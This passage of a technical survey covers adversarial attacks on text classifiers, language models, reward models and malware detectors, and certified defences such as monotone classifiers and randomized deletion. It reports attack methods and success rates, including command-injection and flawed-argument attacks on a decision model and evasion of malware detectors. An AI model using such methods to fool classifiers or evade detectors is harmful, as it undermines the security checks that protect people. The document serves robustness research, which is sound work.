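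Comparing a word directly with its replacement can miss a change in meaning, because word embeddings reflect the contexts in which words occur, and opposites such as "approved" and "rejected" occur in similar contexts. TextFooler and the genetic search of Alzantot and colleagues use embeddings adjusted to push opposites apart, but comparing two words still ignores the surrounding sentence. In one film review, TextFooler changed a "surprisingly romantic ride" to a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".

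Other checks use a language model to test whether the new text is fluent, or a grammar checker to look for errors. Neither would flag the bank's rejection, which is as fluent and grammatical as its approval. Some attacks even use a language model to propose replacements that fit the surrounding text, as "rejected" does.

### TextFooler under stricter checks

Morris and colleagues sorted the conditions that an altered text may have to meet into four kinds:

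- The meaning stays the same.
- The grammar gets no worse.
- The characters overlap enough with the original, for example within a maximum edit distance.
- Readers do not suspect that anyone has altered the text.

The conditions an altered text must meet depend on the attacker's purpose. For example, someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a checker needs correct grammar. A change that preserves the meaning can still change the correct class. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" may do this if the classifier has to tell modern from early modern English.

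Morris and colleagues then showed crowdworkers both the original texts and the versions with which TextFooler and the genetic search had fooled a classifier. They highlighted the differences and asked whether the changes preserved the original meaning. Earlier studies had often asked how similar the two texts were, but people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meaning differs. For each pair, ten people rated their agreement that the meaning was preserved from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's 2.70. On a typical pair, only about five of the ten judges chose the same answer, so the averages are more reliable than single ratings.

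A grammar checker found more errors than in the originals in 50% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 32% of those altered by the genetic search. In a separate test on short film reviews, judges thought a computer had altered 57% of TextFooler's texts and 19% of the originals.

Morris and colleagues used human judgements to set the similarity thresholds. Judges agreed on average that the meaning survived when the swapped words had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 and the whole texts at least 0.98. TextFooler had accepted word pairs with a similarity as low as 0.5. The researchers reran TextFooler's search with the new thresholds and a grammar checker to attack BERT on five collections of texts. For three of the collections, judges rated how well the altered texts kept their meaning.

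| Texts | Success with original checks | Success with stricter checks | Average meaning rating, original and stricter checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 → 4.18 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 → 4.06 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 → 3.94 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated |

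The threshold for word pairs made the most difference. Removing only that threshold raised the success rate to between 53% and 87%. Removing the grammar checker raised it by less than two percentage points.

Morris and colleagues concluded that language models were fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. But the attack success rates they measured probably underestimate how often a valid attack exists. A threshold strict enough to exclude most bad substitutions also excludes some good ones, and the greedy search may have missed combinations that the rules allowed.

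The experiment also found that the genetic search did slightly better than TextFooler when both used the same checks on short film reviews. Its success rate was 95.0% against TextFooler's 91.1% under the loose checks, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones, but it needed about 40 to 160 times as many evaluations of the model. TextFooler had previously appeared stronger, but it had also used looser checks.

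### What readers make of the altered texts

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study with 378 participants and more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. The altered reviews came from nine word-level attacks, including TextFooler, and were meant to fool sentiment classifiers. Participants read each review without seeing its other version and decided whether it was positive or negative.

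Participants assigned the wrong class to 28.1% of the altered texts and 11.2% of the originals. Some of the errors on altered texts therefore reflect ordinary disagreement about reviews, and the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points. Results differed greatly between attacks. Participants chose the original class for 85.9% of TextFooler's texts, which was not significantly below the rate for unaltered reviews. For BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55.4%, barely better than guessing. Both attacks use a language model to propose words that fit the context, so their replacements can be fluent and still change the opinion.

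Readers often suspected that a text had been altered even when they could still tell its class. They thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, against 21.4% of the originals, and the rate for individual attack methods ranged from 46.5% to 68.5%. In the texts they suspected, they identified 45% of the changed words without knowing how many there were. Suspicion grew with the number of changed words, but the share of correct classifications did not depend on that number. The study balanced light and heavy changes, up to 40% of the words, so an attacker who usually makes light changes might arouse less suspicion than these averages suggest.

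Automatic grammar checks missed many of the errors that people noticed. Participants who compared each altered text with its original reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of altered texts, while a checker found errors in only 17.7%.

In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could write better attacks than programs. They asked 43 crowdworkers to replace single words in 170 long film reviews. A web page showed the classifier's answer after every change and highlighted the words that influenced it most. The participants fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews when they could change words freely, and on 48.8% when they had to preserve meaning and grammar.

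Other readers then rated the sentiment of the altered reviews. Only 58% of the successful human attacks had kept the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler, which fooled the classifier on 99.4% of the same reviews. The two sets of texts seemed about equally natural. People needed far fewer attempts, averaging 11 per successful attack that kept the sentiment, compared with 515 for TextFooler, although this doesn't count the evaluations needed for the highlighting. The low human score suggests that it is difficult to preserve an opinion while changing words one at a time, and that poor attack programs are only part of the problem.

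TextFooler can preserve a review's sentiment while changing its meaning. In one example from the study, the reviewer had called a film one of the "dullest" ever, and TextFooler changed the word to "neatest". This reversed the sentence, but readers still rated the review as strongly negative, presumably because the rest of it was. The classifier was therefore wrong when it now labelled the review positive.

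The reviews TextFooler altered usually kept their true class, so most of its successes on them were valid adversarial examples, and BERT and related models were easy to fool. An attacker who wants to spread a particular false story or threat also needs the text to keep its specific message, and many of the same texts fail this stricter standard.

### Attacks on characters and whole messages

If replacing words tends to damage a text, an attacker can make smaller changes or rewrite the whole message. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents Charmer, an attack that inserts, deletes or replaces single characters, including spaces. Charmer first tests how much a change at each position affects the model, then tries every available character at the 20 most promising positions and keeps the best edit. It repeats this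 until the model gives a wrong answer or the attack reaches its limit of 10 edits on most texts and 20 on long news articles.

Against BERT, Charmer succeeded on 97% to 100% of texts in five collections, with an average of 1.1 to 3.7 edits. A faster version also fooled Llama 2, a language model from 2023, in 93.5% to 97.1% of cases with about two edits. Spelling correction did not make such attacks harmless, contrary to common belief. One defence, which groups similar spellings together, had held the success rate to 1% when attackers followed certain rules, such as leaving the first and last letters of each word unchanged. Without these rules, Charmer succeeded every time.

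The main evidence that Charmer's edits preserve meaning is that they are few and that the sentence embeddings stay similar, averaging between 0.85 and 0.95 on BERT. Neither is conclusive, since even a single edit can reverse a sentence, for example by changing "not" to "now". On one collection, TextFooler's word swaps even scored slightly higher on embedding similarity than Charmer's edits, 0.88 against 0.86. But readers classified HotFlip's misspelt news articles almost as well as the originals, so Charmer's success rates are probably closer to the true rate of valid attacks than TextFooler's, though human ratings would be stronger evidence.

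In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used language models to rewrite whole messages. In their main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, one model explains why the target model gave its answer, another turns the explanation into instructions, a third rewrites the message, and a fourth scores how similar the new version is to the original. The process can repeat up to eight more times.

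Dynamic Deceptor attacked GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two leading models of 2024, as they tried to recognise spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. It fooled GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3-70B on 61% to 100%. An earlier method that simply asked a language model for typos, synonyms or paraphrases never succeeded on more than 1.15% of texts.

A language model produced the similarity scores, but Sultana and colleagues found problems when they inspected the texts. The rewritten hate speech was often less aggressive. Spam had often lost its links and phone numbers, and some fake news contained newly invented events. A spammer could put a link back in, but the filter might then reject the message. The attack was most successful against GPT-4o on hate speech, where softening a message can change its correct label. A separate hate speech classifier also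 labelled all of these rewritten messages as not hateful. Sultana and colleagues regard this as evidence that the attack transfers between models, but one would also expect this result if some of the messages were no longer hateful.

### Small edits against models of 2026

A low attack success rate can mean that the model resisted the changes or that the attack produced few valid texts. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide figures that help separate the two. They attacked Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that returns a decision, such as yes or no or one of several options, instead of writing text. Online services use it to screen requests or choose the next action.

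The benchmark has 862 questions and 12 kinds of attack. The researchers counted an attack only if Jev had answered the original question correctly and a review found that the correct answer had not changed. They also resubmitted unaltered questions and got a wrong answer 0.17% of the time, so random variation explains almost none of the successes.

| Attack | Altered questions that passed the review | Success before the review | Success after the review |
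|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases a sentence | 92.8% | 10.4% | 8.0% |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 69.5% | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| Edits characters | 73.4% | 41.2% | 24.1% |
| Adds nearly correct answer options | 18.8% | 38.4% | 8.3% |
| Adds a flawed argument | 69.3% | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| Adds a command to give a wrong answer | 69.3% | 93.1% | 92.0% |

Jev withstood paraphrases well. Nearly all of them preserved the correct answer, and few changed the answer Jev gave. Most of the added options made the question invalid, often by restating the correct answer in other words. About 28 of 100 synonym attacks changed Jev's answer, but only about six of those also passed the review, so most of the apparent successes had probably changed the question.

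The reviewers were language models, and their verdicts matched those of another language model on only about three quarters of a sample of 52 altered questions. They also applied stricter criteria to questions that had fooled a model than to the rest, which may have removed some valid successes and made Jev look slightly more robust than it is. But even before the review, synonyms had fooled Jev far less often than TextFooler had fooled BERT. Character edits remained more effective, but a successful attack typically needed 578 queries.

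The flawed arguments worked much better, although, like padding in spam, they removed nothing from the original. In one case, a customer asked how many virtual cards they could create per day, and Jev correctly chose the limit on cards as what a complete answer should contain. After a passage was added arguing that the number of cards depends on the customer's balance, so the answer must be the balance, Jev chose the balance with a confidence of at least 0.96. Swapping synonyms produced the clumsy question "In what manner many disposable virtual cards can I make per day?", which Jev still answered correctly.

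The same altered questions fooled eight other decision models without further search. Flawed arguments fooled these models on 55% to 96% of the questions they had answered correctly, while synonyms fooled them on only 3% to 10%.

Models that resist a few edits may still fail after many. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked models that search engines use to find and rank passages, and reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a worse answer until it outscores a better one. The search could test 256 candidates at each of up to 512 steps, or about 131,000 in total, compared with at most 1,024 queries per question in *JevAdvBench*.

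With this much effort, the edit searches succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases against models without adversarial training. They took 16 to 122 steps on average, with each failure counted as 512 steps. Training on several kinds of attack at once reduced the success rate of simple character and word edits against the reward model from 93.3% to 62.7%. When a language model proposed the replacement words, the same training reduced the success rate only from 99.3% to 97.0%, but it raised the average number of steps from 49 to 83.

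These attacks don't need to preserve the meaning of the edited text, because an irrelevant passage that turns into nonsense is still irrelevant, and ranking it first is still a mistake. But an edit can also improve a text. If the worse answer names Sydney as the capital of Australia, replacing "Sydney" with "Canberra" makes it correct, so it deserves a higher score. The success criterion counts such repairs as successful attacks, though they are unlikely to explain success rates near 100%. The tested models had at most three billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models of 2026.

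Training a search model on simple character and word edits gave little protection against added text. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raised the passage's score in 31.2% of tests without this training and 29.5% with it. Training on inserted text reduced the rate to 10.2%.

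## Guarantees against added material and bounded edits, 2018 to 2026

Training on attacked samples made many detectors harder to evade, but several failed again when attackers used a better search method or a new kind of change. A certificate guarantees that no change within a stated limit will alter the classifier's answer on a given input, however the attacker searches for one.

Discrete inputs help the defender because the set of possible perturbations is often finite. A program either has a feature or lacks it, and a word has a limited number of synonyms. But the set is still far too large to check one version at a time. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) calculate in *RS-Del* that more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files lie within 128 byte edits of a 10-kilobyte file. The defender therefore needs an argument that covers all the versions together, and the simplest one applies to attacks that only add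 material.

### Monotone classifiers and what they cost

Write x ≤ x′ if every feature is at least as high in x′ as in x. A classifier with malice score f is monotone if

$$x\le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\le f(x')$$

An additive attack can only raise features, so x ≤ x′ and therefore f(x′) ≥ f(x). If f(x) was above the alarm threshold, f(x′) is above it too.

This proof does not depend on how many additions the attacker makes or what the attacker knows, so the guarantee holds even against a white-box attacker who can make the file as long as they like.

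The drawback is that harmless features can no longer lower a program's score. In a linear detector, this means no weight may be negative. The toy app detector from earlier gave +4 for sending text messages and −4 for a high-score table, and raised an alarm above 0. A harmless game with both features scored 0 and passed. If the defender replaces the −4 with 0, the game scores 4, the same as a malicious app whose only feature is sending text messages, so any threshold that catches the malicious app also flags the game.

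Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, measured this trade-off on Windows programs. They examined the 13 kinds of feature in an existing detector to determine in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. They reversed some features so that the easy change would raise the value. For example, a trusted company's signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so they set the feature to 1 for a program without the signature and 0 for a program with it. They dropped features that attackers can easily change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and kept all or part of eight kinds.

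Incer and colleagues trained both detectors on scans from before a given date, tested them on later scans, and repeated this for five dates. With false alarms at about 1%, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware on average and the monotone one 61.9%. They call this drop of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. But the monotone detector also had only about half of the 200,000 features, so the drop reflects both monotonicity and the missing features.

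A defender can recover most of the loss by running the monotone detector alongside an ordinary one and raising an alarm if either does. One such pair caught 73% of malware at the same rate of false alarms. The monotone detector caught 56%, and an attacker limited to the foreseen changes cannot disguise that malware from it. Only the ordinary detector caught the other 17%, which an attacker could still alter to evade detection.

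Microsoft adopted this arrangement in late 2018, when it added monotone classifiers to the cloud service behind its Defender antivirus. These classifiers detect less malware overall than the ordinary ones used alongside them, but they catch some that harmless features would otherwise hide. In a post soon after the Cylance bypass, Microsoft reported that one of them was alone in blocking malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month.

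The post also shows that the guarantee depends on correctly judging what attackers can add. Microsoft's monotone classifiers ignore digital signatures because some malware authors had obtained trusted certificates by impersonating real companies. Incer and colleagues had assumed that malware could not gain a trusted signature, so an attacker who obtained one in the name of a company on their list could lower the score.

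*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the same idea to execution logs, which a detector reads while the program runs. Each new line in the log can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so harmless-looking activity cannot offset an earlier suspicious act.

### Features that attackers can only raise

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, separated two requirements for a guarantee: none of the changes available to the attacker lowers any feature, and the classifier is monotone in the features. A detector that meets both is robust to those changes.

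Many common features fail the first condition. If a feature records what share of a file's bytes are zeros, an attacker can lower it by adding other bytes. The standard EMBER features for Windows programs include such shares. Gimenez and colleagues trained monotone boosted trees on these features and ran eight automatic attacks on 200 malicious programs. Of these programs, 26.5% evaded detection, compared with 25.0% for ordinary boosted trees. Monotonicity did not reduce evasion because the attacks could still lower the features.

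No attack evaded the monotone trees when they used 40 features chosen by hand to be hard to reduce. But they scored a random malicious program above a random harmless one only 76.2% of the time, compared with 92.3% for ordinary trees on the same features. The ordinary trees still stopped 99.0% of the attacks, so in this test the formal guarantee added little protection and made the detector much worse at separating malicious programs from harmless ones. Each attack had only 60 seconds per program, though, and might have evaded the ordinary trees more often with more time.

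Gimenez and colleagues also proved a converse: every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitable features. A short version of the argument takes the detector's own verdict as the only feature, with 1 for an alarm and 0 for none. Because the detector is robust, no permitted change can turn a 1 into a 0, and a rule that raises an alarm at 1 is monotone. (Their own proof uses the score instead of the verdict. This leaves a gap, because their definition of robustness allows a score to fall as long as it stays above the threshold.)

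The result shows that if an accurate robust detector exists, an equally accurate monotone one exists too, so the poor accuracy of monotone detectors is a problem with their features. It doesn't help find better features, because the argument starts from a detector that is already robust.

Sometimes the right feature for a monotone classifier is a combination of other features. Suppose an attacker can replace one function for opening files with an equivalent one. The count of the first function falls and the count of the second rises, but their sum stays the same, so the classifier can safely use the sum. Gimenez and colleagues built a network called ERDALT that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. On the EMBER features, it stopped 96.0% of attacks, against 82.0% for an ordinary network, and was slightly better at telling malware from harmless programs. ERDALT offers a guarantee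 only if the examples include every effect that the attacker's changes can have on the features.

The researchers did even better with a simpler method, an ordinary random forest trained without any feature whose value a known attack had lowered. It stopped every attack in the test and ranked malware above harmless programs 95.2% of the time, but it is not guaranteed to stop new attacks.

### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

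Herzog and colleagues tried to make monotone detectors more accurate by changing how they combine features. Their detector, MalSets, turns each feature into a list of numbers. Adding the lists up would let harmless features cancel malicious ones, so it keeps the largest value at each position instead. If S is the set of features in an app, φⱼ(s) the number at position j for feature s, and o the set of features that the attacker adds, then

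$$r_j(S)=\max_{s\in S}\varphi_j(s),\qquad r_j(S\cup o)=\max\big(r_j(S),\,r_j(o)\big)\ge r_j(S)$$

No addition can lower any position. A toy detector with two positions and three features shows why this is necessary but not sufficient.

| Feature | Position A (suspicious) | Position B (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Sends text messages | 4 | 0 |
| Contains a map screen | −3 | 2 |
| Contains a high-score table | −2 | 5 |

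The malware has only the first feature, and the attacker adds the other two. The detector raises an alarm above 0.

| How the detector computes its score | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sums each position, then takes A − B | 4 − 0 = 4 | −1 − 7 = −8 |
| Takes the maximum of each position, then A − B | 4 − 0 = 4 | 4 − 5 = −1 |
| Takes the maximum of each position, then A + 0.5B | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 |

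With the maximum, the evidence in position A remains, but the attacker can still raise position B until it outweighs A. The method in the last row prevents this by allowing no negative weights in the final step, as MalSets does. The rest of the network can remain unrestricted because each feature passes through it separately before the maximum is taken. By contrast, when Herzog and colleagues forced every weight of an ordinary network to be non-negative, its F1 score fell from 37.5 to 13.1 out of 100. Restricting only its last layer left it completely vulnerable to attack.

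MalSets can also use features that did not exist when it was trained, because it turns any string into an embedding with a general text encoder. Most Android detectors use a fixed list of perhaps 10,000 strings, but 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had not occurred in the training year. A fixed list is especially a problem for monotone detectors, which must score a harmless app at least as high as any malware whose recognised features all appear in it. This overlap affected 32% of malware with the fixed list and 3% when the detector could use every string.

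The data consisted of 224,965 apps uploaded to Google Play from 2021 to 2024. The detectors trained on the apps from 2021, and the test covered the 30 months from July 2022. Every month, each detector received labels for 400 new apps, usually those it was least certain about. Five attacks could insert up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps:

- Blind random choice from all the available code.
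- Random choice from code that adds a feature the detector reads.
- EvadeDroid, which makes random additions and keeps those that lower the score.
- AdvDroidZero's tree search.
- The white-box code transplantation of Pierazzi and colleagues.

These attacks evaded non-monotone detectors with an average of 61% to 96% of the malware those detectors had originally caught. Even blind random choice reached 62%. None of the five attacks evaded MalSets or another fully monotone detector. As in the tests of REPLICANT, the researchers calculated how each addition would change the features without building the modified apps.

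| Detector | F1 without an attack | Success of the white-box attack | F1 when all new malware is attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5 | 100% | 0.0 |
| DeepDrebin (simple network) | 37.5 | 100% | 17.4 |
| DRMD (best earlier detector) | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3 |
| MalSets with an unrestricted final step | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |

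The guarantee lowered MalSets' F1 score by a fifth, from 48.1 to 38.4, but MalSets still scored far above the older monotone design and slightly above the simple network. Under attack, its lead over the unrestricted version is smaller in the last column than in the third, because the monthly updates included attacked apps and the unrestricted version learned from them. It reached 36.7, within about two points of MalSets, and both figures vary by one or two points between training runs. The gap widened to about eight points when the attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident in its wrong answer, so that the app was less likely to be selected for labelling.

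Herzog and colleagues placed removal and obfuscation out of scope, so the guarantee does not cover attacks such as DroidBreaker.

### Insertions and deletions in PDFs

Chen and colleagues had already looked for guarantees that cover deletions as well as insertions, but they limited how much the attacker may change. The objects in a PDF form a tree, with branches for things such as the pages and the metadata. In their data, 42 branches could hang directly from the root. They allowed the attacker to insert or delete anything within one or two of these branches. The branch for pages alone has 1,195 yes/no features, which gives 2¹¹⁹⁵ possible combinations.

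To cover all the combinations, their method lets each feature in the branch take any value from 0 to 1 and calculates the lowest and highest value that every later quantity in the network could have. For example, if two such features have weights of 2 and −3, their weighted sum must lie between −3 and 2. If the network still labels the file malicious across the whole final range, no change within the branch can evade it. Verified robust accuracy is the share of test files for which this check succeeds. Chen and colleagues also used these ranges in training to reduce the worst possible loss along with the ordinary one.

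The table shows verified robust accuracy on about 3,400 malicious PDFs.

| Detector | False alarms | Insertions in one branch | Deletions in one branch | Deletions in two branches | Insertions anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 0% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% |
| Monotone trees | 1.78% | 99.0% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Trained on one-branch changes | 0.56% | 91.9% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 0% |
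| Also trained on insertions anywhere | 1.89% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 89.0% |

The monotone trees withstand any insertion but hardly any deletion, because they can treat features only as evidence of malice and lose that evidence when the features are deleted. The deletion columns overstate this weakness, since some of the deletions would also remove the exploit and leave a harmless file. Chen and colleagues therefore also tested attacks that kept the files working. They added a new move to an evolutionary search, which shifts the exploit to a different place in the document so that the original location can be deleted. This search evaded the monotone trees with every file, changing at most about ten features. The move did not work against the network in the third row, so a second version of the search spread its insertions and deletions over different branches. It needed at least 263 feature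 changes to evade that network. A third version combined both approaches against the network in the last row, which still detected 44% of the files after three weeks.

The ranges overestimate what an attacker can do, because they include values between 0 and 1 that no real file can have. A verified score of 0% therefore doesn't prove that an attack exists. One network trained on attacked PDFs without ranges withstood a gradient attack on 84.6% of files when the attacker could insert features in one branch, but its verified score was 0%. These results show only that the true share of safe files is between 0% and 84.6%.

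### Checking all synonyms at once

Guaranteeing that a text classifier's answer stays the same after any one-word change would be a mistake, because swapping "superb" for "awful" should change the answer. Huang and colleagues make this point about word substitutions in general and note that Robin Jia and colleagues had avoided the problem by restricting the attacker to synonyms.

Jia and colleagues' 2019 method applies ranges to embeddings. In the toy embeddings, "good" is at (0.9, 0.2) and "fine" is at (0.7, 0.3), so a box from 0.7 to 0.9 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.3 in the second contains both. If the classifier's score is twice the first number plus the second, "good" scores 2.0, "fine" scores 1.7, and the lowest score anywhere in the box is 1.6. The defender passes the boxes for all word positions through the network together. A 50-word text with ten synonyms per word has about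 10⁵² versions, but the defender needs only 50 boxes to cover them.

The bound of 1.6 is lower than the score of either word because no word lies at the corner of the box at (0.7, 0.2). Such gaps tend to grow from layer to layer, so the method may fail to certify a text even when no synonym swap can change its classification. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) describes these methods as often slow and overly cautious.

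Their own method limits how fast a network's output can change. Let Mⱼ be an upper limit on the rate at which output F responds to input number j, and let Tⱼₖ limit how fast that rate itself changes as input number k changes. If the attacker moves the embeddings by δ, then

$$|F(x+\delta)-F(x)|\;\le\;\sum_j M_j|\delta_j|+\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}T_{jk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

With a single input, M = 2, T = 3 and δ = 0.2, the output can change by at most 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46. If the predicted class's lead is too large for such changes to erase, no synonym swap of that size changes the prediction.

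During training, Bouri and colleagues penalise large values of both M and T. On a collection of Yahoo texts, this gave a certified accuracy of 90.7%, which they report as about 23.4% better than limiting M alone. The improvement must come from the training, because if M really limits the rate everywhere between the original and the altered text, the first sum is already a valid bound and adding the second can only loosen it. Penalising T presumably helps by making the network smoother.

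The guarantee covers two older types of network, convolutional and LSTM, but not the transformers behind current language models. It also depends on the quality of the synonym list. Bouri and colleagues use each word's nearest neighbours in an embedding, but human judges had found that attacks using such neighbours often changed the meaning. A certificate can therefore require the classifier to treat two texts alike even when their meanings differ, and it does not cover attacks that use synonyms missing from the list.

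### Voting on shortened copies

Boxes and monotone features don't suit detectors like MalConv, which read raw bytes. Inserting a single byte shifts every byte after it, so a Hamming distance certificate, which covers only replaced bytes, gives no useful guarantee against padding in the middle of a file. RS-Del, a method by Huang and colleagues, covers insertions, deletions and replacements together and works with any classifier.

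It makes many copies of a file and deletes each byte of each copy with a fixed probability p, for example 99.5%. The classifier, trained on files shortened this way, labels every copy, and the majority label is the final result. Let μ be the share of copies that the classifier labels malicious.

Suppose an attacker replaces r bytes. The random deletion removes all r of them from a copy with probability pʳ, and such a copy could equally well have come from the original file. At most a share of 1 − pʳ of the copies still contains a replaced byte. Even if every one of those copies now votes "harmless", the malicious share is at least

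$$\mu-(1-p^r)=\mu-1+p^r$$

Huang and colleagues proved that the same bound holds for any mixture of r insertions, deletions and replacements. With ν as the share of votes needed for an alarm, the detector's answer is safe up to an edit distance of

$$r^*=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1+\nu-\mu)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

With p = 0.995 and ν = 0.5, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 138 bytes and a 90% vote gives 101. A higher p extends the radius but leaves the classifier less input. The defender can only estimate μ from a sample of copies, usually about a thousand, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence.

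On a dataset from public sources, MalConv was 96.5% accurate when it read only one byte in 200, compared with 98.9% on complete files, and the median radius was 137 bytes. At p = 99.9%, the radius rose to 688 bytes but accuracy fell to 83.7%. On a second dataset, collected from VirusTotal, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% even at p = 99%, and the median radius was only 68 bytes.

A radius of 137 bytes was about 0.06% of a typical file's length in the first dataset, and malware authors can add far more than that. If the attacker only adds bytes, the malicious share of the vote is at least pʳμ, because a copy loses all r added bytes with probability pʳ. The table shows this minimum at p = 99.5% for a file whose copies all voted "malicious" before the attack.

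| Added bytes | Guaranteed share of malicious votes |
|---|---|
| 100 | 61% |
| 138 | 50% |
| 500 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | Practically 0% |

The attacks on MalConv in 2018 added between 500 and 10,000 bytes. To guarantee a majority after 10,000 added bytes, the defender would have to delete all but about one byte in 14,400. A million-byte file would shrink to about 70 bytes, hardly enough for a detector to recognise anything.

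Because only malicious files need the guarantee, the defender can guarantee a larger radius by flagging a file when well under half of its copies are classified as malicious. By adjusting this threshold, Huang and colleagues raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes at the same accuracy. By the formula, a radius that large requires flagging a file when about 5% of its copies are classified as malicious. This radius would cover the smallest of the 2018 attacks but not those that add thousands of bytes.

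Small certified radii can still be useful. Huang and colleagues ran a widely used type of hand-written detection rule on a sample of programs and found that in 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker could therefore probably evade most such rules with fewer edits than the certificate covers. Voting also helped somewhat beyond the certified radius. In tests of six published attacks with no limit on edits, four succeeded least often against RS-Del. For an attack that moves instructions to other parts of the program, RS-Del lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points.

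### What robust Windows detectors cost in use

The value of this protection depends on what else the defender gives up. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) trained 30 Windows detectors on the same programs from 2017 or earlier. They gave each detector separate scores from 0 to 1 for detection on programs similar to the training set, detection on programs from 2019 to 2022, resistance to attacks, and speed on an ordinary processor. The attacks rewrote part of the file header, injected up to 4,096 bytes after the headers, or added whole sections from harmless programs, sometimes totaling megabytes.

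| Detector | Detection | Detection on later programs | Resistance to attacks | Speed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| BBDnn, a network that reads raw bytes | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn, voting on fixed-size pieces | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn with RS-Del | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
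| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| MalConv with RS-Del | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

The winner, a set of boosted decision trees that uses features designed by experts, has no certificate. RS-Del barely affected detection on similar programs, but it made both networks in the table far slower. The speed score is e⁻ᵗ, where t is the time per file in seconds, so BBDnn's drop from 0.98 to 0.05 means about three seconds per file instead of about 0.02. A laptop scanning thousands of files would take hours instead of a minute or so. Cutting each file into pieces, classifying each piece once and combining the votes avoids the delay and can also provide certificates.

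More surprisingly, RS-Del lowered both networks' resistance to attacks, even though its test was easier. Ponte and colleagues tried only altered programs made to fool other detectors, because attacking the certified detectors directly would have taken too much computing. The resistance score averages over attacks of all sizes up to the largest, so a guarantee for the first hundred bytes or so adds almost nothing to it. RS-Del slightly helped two weaker networks, raising one's score from 0.06 to 0.11 and the other's from 0.01 to 0.04.

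None of the 30 detectors was monotone, so the benchmark didn't test a guarantee against unlimited additions. The ranking also depends heavily on the weight given to speed. Without the speed score, BBDnn with RS-Del rises from 22nd place to fourth, which may be more relevant to a company that scans files on its own servers and can tolerate slower scans.

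## The same model attacked through pixels, embeddings and tokens, 2023 to 2026

Attacks on images and attacks on text usually target different models, so a difference in how well they work may come from the models as much as from the inputs. Models that accept both images and text remove part of this problem. They also make a third kind of attack possible, in which the attacker directly changes the embeddings, the numbers that the network computes from the tokens.

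### Pixels and characters

CLIP, released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce embeddings in the same space. It classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's embedding with those of captions such as "a photo of a cat". Its text encoder can also sort news articles by topic. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked three versions of CLIP through both inputs. They changed ImageNet photographs by at most 2/255 per pixel, and used the Charmer attack to change one character per article in news articles from AG News.

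| Model | Photographs, before attack | Photographs, after attack | News, before attack | News, after one changed character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 77.2% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 37.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 67.3% | 35.8% |

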